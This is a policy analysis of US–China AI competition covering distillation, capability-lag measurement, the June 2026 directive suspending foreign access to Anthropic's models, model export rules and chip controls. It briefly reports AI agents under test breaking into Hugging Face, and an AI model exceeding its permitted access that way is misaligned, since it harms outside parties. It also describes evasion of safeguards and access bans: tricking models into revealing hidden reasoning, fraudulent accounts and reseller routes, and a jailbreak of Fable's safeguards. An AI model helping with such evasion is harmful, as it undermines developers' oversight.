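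Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations, with good reason. They guessed where users lived from the time of day, counting all activity before 18:00 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so the "Chinese" group probably includes activity from the European working day and the American morning. V3 was also released in the window after the December 2024 rules, and it would have drawn programmers to such projects anyway. The comparison of papers uses counts rather than shares, and the counts would rise if China were simply publishing more AI research of every kind.

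China's government was also promoting open-source software before the chip controls began. After R1's success, companies had a commercial reason to release open models as DeepSeek had. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as one reason. The controls may well have strengthened the trend, but nobody has shown how much.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". In the original 2015 technique, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so a competitor has to train its student on the text alone.

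The developer first collects questions or tasks that cover the skill it wants. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good questions are now often the hardest part to get, and that a typical set has about a million. The developer sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. American companies now mostly hide this reasoning, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing it. The developer then discards wrong or poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

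Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a small example of training a Chinese model on an American model's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too much on this method would leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

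Distillation passes on some skills better than others, and small students lose more. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and Epoch AI compared their scores on two mathematics tests and a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97% | 80% | 72% |
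| Large student | 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 93% | 56% | 49% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 29% | 34% |

A developer who looked only at the MATH scores would think that the small student had learned nearly everything.

The student does not get the teacher's parameters, its training data or the software that trained it. It also cannot get the full benefit of reinforcement learning from the teacher's answers, because it has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Nathan Lambert, points out that producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A student company therefore still needs chips and engineers who can run the process. Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity applies, because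 a teacher's answers are most useful to a company that already knows how to train a good model.

Some users need to copy only one ability of an American model. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese military intelligence unit could not put classified material into a foreign company's model. Its researchers had GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries to do the same job inside the military's own network.

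### The American accusation

American complaints about distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

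In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round bans on Chinese customers by using resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing paid subscriptions among teams and switching automatically to another route when one closed. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advised American developers to share intelligence and to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful.

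The agencies also called V3's $5.6 million price misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That may be true, but their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude, all released after R1 came out in January 2025. These could have helped with later updates, but not with the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

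China rejected the charges. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington called them a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The foreign ministry said the country's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology (CNN, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). But at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had privately told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, though they made no firm commitment.

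Distillation is a standard technique that American companies routinely use on their own models. It is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse the ordinary technique with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

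### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026, denied that distillation explained the model's gains and credited changes to its design.

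Some distillation almost certainly took place. Lambert notes that Chinese models' output sometimes identifies them as Claude, which would result from training on Claude's text. The volume is less certain. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. The American open model Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training, so this is enough to make a real difference to MiniMax.

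DeepSeek's share may not be negligible, though Lambert considers it so. Under the same assumption, it comes to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek may also have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic missed.

The growing role of reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to doubt that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks a teacher model's answers now serve mainly to start a student model off in a new field, and that much work remains before the student performs well. The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3, but the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's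 output to train it. The agencies have intelligence that outsiders lack, but they did not publish an estimate of how much the data improved K3.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model severalfold, but not tenfold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so it contributed at most a factor of six in this case.

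A better test would be what happens when the supply stops. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, expects Chinese companies would not slow down much. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent start-ups that lack a large technology company's data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

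American companies stepped up their efforts to block distillation in the autumn of 2026, but Washington restricted rented compute in November, so any slowdown will have at least two possible causes. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan suggests a way to tell them apart. He expects the loss of distillation to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of compute to delay the large training runs behind new flagship models.

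### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by giving many models the same tests. They take a follower's score, find the earliest leading model that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

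Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many tests. The British government's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for those skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

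| Study | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open models since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, mainly Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
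| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into its data, so private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. The gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on a long attack it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been the best model even when it was released.

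The date of a study also matters, because each new release changes the result. Leading companies bring out major models only every few months, so a one-month difference between two studies means little. All these studies leave out models that American companies use internally but have not released.

The British institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not give a lag in months, but it found a wide gap:

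| Test | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 28.5 | Step 17 | Step 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used all of this ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that K3's overall hacking score is based on a single set of tests.

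K3 did much better on general tests, and distillation could explain the difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, its training data would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The institutes did not test this hypothesis, and Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking.

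### A simple model of compute and lag

A rough estimate of the lag that a compute shortage should cause starts from "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If better methods let a company train the same model with a third of the chips, its effective compute has tripled.

Suppose that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year and that the leader always has *k* times as much as the follower. The follower matches the leader's present level after *L* years, when its own effective compute has grown *k*-fold. That happens when *G*ᴸ = *k*, so:

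Lag in years = ln *k* / ln *G*

With *G* = 10, a fivefold advantage gives a lag of 8.4 months and a tenfold advantage gives 12 months.

The current value of *G* is uncertain, but two estimates from 2024 are a useful starting point. Epoch AI found that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al.) found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying 4.5 by 2.8 gives a *G* of about 13. Progress seems to have sped up since then, so the table includes higher values.

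| Yearly growth, *G* | Lag if *k* = 5 | Lag if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 months | 12.0 months |
| 13 | 7.5 months | 10.8 months |
| 30 | 5.7 months | 8.1 months |
| 100 | 4.2 months | 6.0 months |

A tenfold advantage in compute (*k* = 10) is realistic, and perhaps too low for the smaller Chinese companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet the observed lag in general ability is three or four months, much less than the 11 months the formula gives for *G* = 13. Compute growth alone can't explain the difference, because a four-month lag with the same *k* would require *G* = 1,000.

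With *G* = 13, a lag of three to four months implies that the leader's effective advantage is only a factor of about 1.9 to 2.4, so something has made up for a factor of four or five. Distillation could account for most of this if Epoch AI's guess is right. Chinese companies may also put a larger share of their compute into their best model, copy methods quickly, or tune their models to the public tests. There is some support for tuning, since the lag on private tests is eight to ten months, much closer to what compute alone would predict.

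The formula also assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, an assumption that fails when someone invents a new method. DeepSeek's R1 took perhaps a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, so the formula would put it 11 months behind, but it came out four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. OpenAI's lead had come largely from a new method, which DeepSeek could reproduce without matching OpenAI's compute.

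If controls double the leader's compute advantage, the lag grows by ln 2 / ln *G* years, whatever the advantage was before. That is about three months when *G* is 13 and less than two when *G* is 100. Faster progress shortens the lag even if the follower gains no ground in compute. If the leader keeps ten times the follower's compute (*k* = 10), raising *G* from 13 to 30 cuts the lag from about 11 months to 8. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and some of that fall may reflect a faster-moving field.

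## Export controls on AI models and the states that depend on them, 2025–2026

Chip controls limit the models a follower country can train, but not its access to models that American companies have already trained. In January 2025 the US government wrote a rule to stop the most advanced of these from leaving the country as files, then dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it went much further and ordered one company, Anthropic, to stop foreigners from using its two best models. The order lasted only 18 days, but it alarmed many governments, including those of close allies, because almost no country outside the United States and China has its own frontier developer.

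### The weights rule of January 2025

Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered chips, put weights on the American control list for the first time. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the Bureau of Industry and Security thought that no existing model met the criteria but expected that some soon would.

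An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States or in one of 18 favoured places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, but Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that they had to store the weights securely. The bureau would normally have refused licences for companies based elsewhere.

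The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful open one, so the limit would have risen as open models grew. If an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations had been published, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have needed a licence. This sensibly avoided controlling what followers already had, but training compute is a rough measure of ability. An efficient open model can match a closed one trained with several times as much compute, and the rule would still have controlled the closed one.

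Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. A trade group for software and AI companies complained that worldwide controls would discourage the use of American technology, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Allies outside the favoured group also objected. The Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, so there is no record of how it would have worked. The bureau did not formally remove the rule, along with the listing of weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

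### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against requests for hacking help, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

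The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had uncovered only a few minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

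Both accounts could be partly right. The flaws may have been minor while officials worried about what else the method might make the model do. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the problem look small, but the government's letter did not detail its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government had stronger evidence.

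Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June the department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Fable became available worldwide again the next day, while Mythos returned only to a set of American organisations.

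### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. It had used such letters before to block chip sales. In Rozenshtein's analysis of what such a control could legally cover, model weights fit export law best, but ordinary customers never receive them because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, possibly including some needed to fix the fault. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology.

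It is much less clear that simply using a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access. The bureau had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which suggests it doubted that it already had this power.

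The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to stop goods from reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever been used to justify a ban that applied to all foreigners. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, a question that the order's withdrawal left unresolved.

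With the order lifted and the weights listing gone, no published American export rule appears to apply specifically to AI models in December 2026. But the government could send another letter, and it has other ways to influence releases. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Compliance Week. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and compute to test them. Mayer Brown reports that another developer, at the government's request, initially limited its new models to a small group of partners. These arrangements may restrict foreign access as much as a licence rule would, and they are harder for foreign customers to predict. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed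 signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

### What states without a frontier developer can own

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, ask which parts of AI capability other states can realistically own. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

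| Capability | What a state needs | Cost | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Data centres under its own control | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, and usually the model |
| Adapting models | Further training on its own languages and data | Under $10 million per model | An open-weight model to start from |
| Governing models | Control of its data, legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Cooperation from foreign suppliers |
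| Testing models | Skilled evaluators and a way to train more | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models |
| Training at the leaders' pace | Huge clusters, a great deal of electricity, experienced researchers | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Out of reach for nearly all |

The last row is out of reach mainly because the cost keeps growing. The cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a state that matched a $100 million run today would need about $4.3 billion to match a leading run three years later. Growth may be slowing, but the gap is already large. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it still depends on American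 chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a determined state can usually build something like last year's model. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a model is enough for much everyday cyber defence, including sorting through logs and deciding which faults to fix first. It may not be enough against attackers who have newer models.

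They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, to keep an open-weight model on their own machines, and to practise switching to it. The open-weight backup seems their best proposal, and it is fairly cheap. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, leaving no room for the model to work in. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2–3 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 a chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters. Serving a whole government would take many more. The chips would still come from abroad, but once installed they would keep working even if Washington blocked further sales.

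Their proposal to negotiate guarantees of access looks weaker. They want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting models, consult allies first and exempt them where possible. But they describe how, despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. A government that believes it faces an emergency may not consult anyone first. Still, published criteria might have led to a narrower order in June. Some allies also have leverage, such as the Dutch government's control over exports of ASML's machines.

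Woodward and Rogoyski may overstate the harm done in June. Fable had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so most users had hardly begun to depend on it and could go back to the models they had used the week before. A year-long denial would be much more serious, especially if attackers could still get the newer model or something close to it.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

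A developer can also choose to withhold a model's weights and offer the model only through its own servers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses the consequences mathematically for three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal or distill a model or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often with little money.

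Suppose that while the developer withholds its model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, publishing the weights at the start raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by:

Added capability = *q* × e^(−λt)

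The first row of the table uses Commey's baseline rates, with the model equally useful to both sides. The other rows are two of Commey's test cases. All three rows use a one-year horizon.

| Case | Adversaries' λ | Defenders' λ | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries find substitutes a little faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
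| Adversaries are faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, withholding holds defenders back more than the adversaries it is aimed at, but the difference is small. Commey also adds up each group's time with a substitute over all future years, giving later years less weight. With a yearly discount rate of ρ, the total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage of about two months.

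Opportunistic attackers complicate the choice because they have almost no substitutes for the model. Their λ is therefore close to zero, and publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. In the baseline, early access for defenders ranks first and publication with safeguards a close second. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent, early access in 31.3 per cent and permanent control in 18.3 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges for illustration.

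Commey's most important assumption has little to do with attackers: it is that publishing a model brings wider benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey also fixes how the four policies rank in providing these benefits. In the baseline they are worth 0.34 a year under publication with safeguards and 0.08 under permanent control. Over time the difference comes to 0.26 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.74, which is more than the 0.35 by which publication with safeguards beats permanent control overall. If publication brought no extra benefits of this kind, permanent control would rank first with the other baseline numbers unchanged. Someone who doubts those benefits can therefore accept everything Commey says about delay and still prefer to withhold the model.

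Nobody has measured the rates either. The British AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that both sides may find substitutes sooner than the baseline assumes. If each side waited six months on average for a substitute, publication would add only 0.14 to either side's capability after a year. But Commey points out that a small hospital can't use a model as soon as it is released.

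Restrictions on AI models can hamper defenders, as one incident shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

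### Chinese models as the alternative

After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order also conflicted with Washington's policy of persuading other countries to adopt American AI. China had earlier gained customers when the United States refused to sell armed drones, and it could plausibly gain them again if the United States withheld models.

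There is little direct evidence that customers are turning to other suppliers. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese AI, but these are opinions. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models, which is some evidence that they expected demand.

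Usage figures do not isolate the effect of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in late 2024, and about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same set of models, and the rise began long before June. Price is an obvious alternative explanation. Gordon (2026) notes that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

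A better test would compare Anthropic's American and foreign customers. Both lost Fable on the same day, but the foreign customers had more reason to fear it would happen again. If a larger share of them then switched to Chinese models, that fear would be a likely cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Customers who needed Fable's full ability had little reason to choose a Chinese model, because the closest replacements were American. The US government could have cut those off too.

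Chinese models also carry political risks. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese models, an association of small technology companies urged it to keep them available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open-weight models in general. If Washington also pressed its allies to avoid Chinese models, a state it had already cut off from American ones could lose its fallback too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a website or cloud service for them. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. A state with a stored copy could keep using it, but would fall further behind with each new model it could not download.

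## Licensed, smuggled and rented chips in China's AI, 2025–2026

Chinese AI companies can get Nvidia's computing power by buying chips that Washington has licensed, buying smuggled ones, or renting chips in other countries. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing scheme, then offered China better chips than any it had been able to buy legally, and then moved to restrict renting. Beijing meanwhile kept out most of the chips on offer.

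### Licences for the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. When the administration shelved it in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued warnings instead, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The bureau said that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military use, and that a foreign company doing such training might be added to the Entity List.

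These warnings did not clearly forbid renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's performance measure, nearly seven times as much as Nvidia's earlier chip for China, the H20. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

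The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and military use is forbidden. An independent American laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they incur a 25 per cent tariff on the way to the laboratory, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

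The new policy applied only to chips going to China and Macau. A Chinese company might get a licence for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but the bureau would normally refuse it the same chips for one in Malaysia. Some Chinese companies had apparently been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries anyway, and on 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that such sales needed a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau described the reminder as clarifying a requirement dating from 2023.

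### Approved and delivered chips

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Far fewer chips arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

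Nobody has published the number of chips delivered, but it must be a small fraction of 879,000 unless shipments rose sharply after July. The difference between approvals and deliveries matters because the approved chips would have had about as much processing power as all of Huawei's expected 2026 output of AI chips.

Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes reports that Chinese regulators were approving imports selectively and in some cases requiring buyers to buy Chinese chips too, under a "70:30" ratio. By December China had in effect blocked the H200, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. It adds that a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong and that Beijing could let them in gradually. A stockpile that large is hard to reconcile with the "very few" shipments reported in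 July, so either deliveries increased later or some of these chips came by another route.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to cover who uses a chip as well as who receives it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, or in Macau. Companies with a parent in one of these places also count.

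The limit is a combined performance score of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s or H200s. The bureau counts linked data centres as one if they share their work. Training DeepSeek's V3 on that many chips would take about five months. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to train a model like V3 abroad, slowly, but not the much larger models they now want to build.

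The requirement also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. A centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The bureau will decide case by case, but operators in Southeast Asia expect licences to be hard to get, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

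One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance, for example, could rent chips to choose which videos to show TikTok users, if the chips were used for nothing else and the exporter reported the arrangement to the bureau. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. These limits may be difficult to enforce, because ByteDance and Alibaba also develop advanced AI models.

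The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts recipients with an American parent company if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight note that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the deal involves only approved companies.

The bureau also said that part of this was already law. According to the bureau, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. But the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting, the bureau had earlier advised that remote use is not an export, and the bill on remote access has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau clearly has the authority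 for every part of the new rule, which leaves room for a challenge in court.

### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimated China's supply of compute from company reports, chip sales and accounts of overseas data centres. It expressed each stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same 8-bit arithmetic performance.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
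|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same figure. The match supports the total a little, but both estimates are so uncertain that it could be luck.

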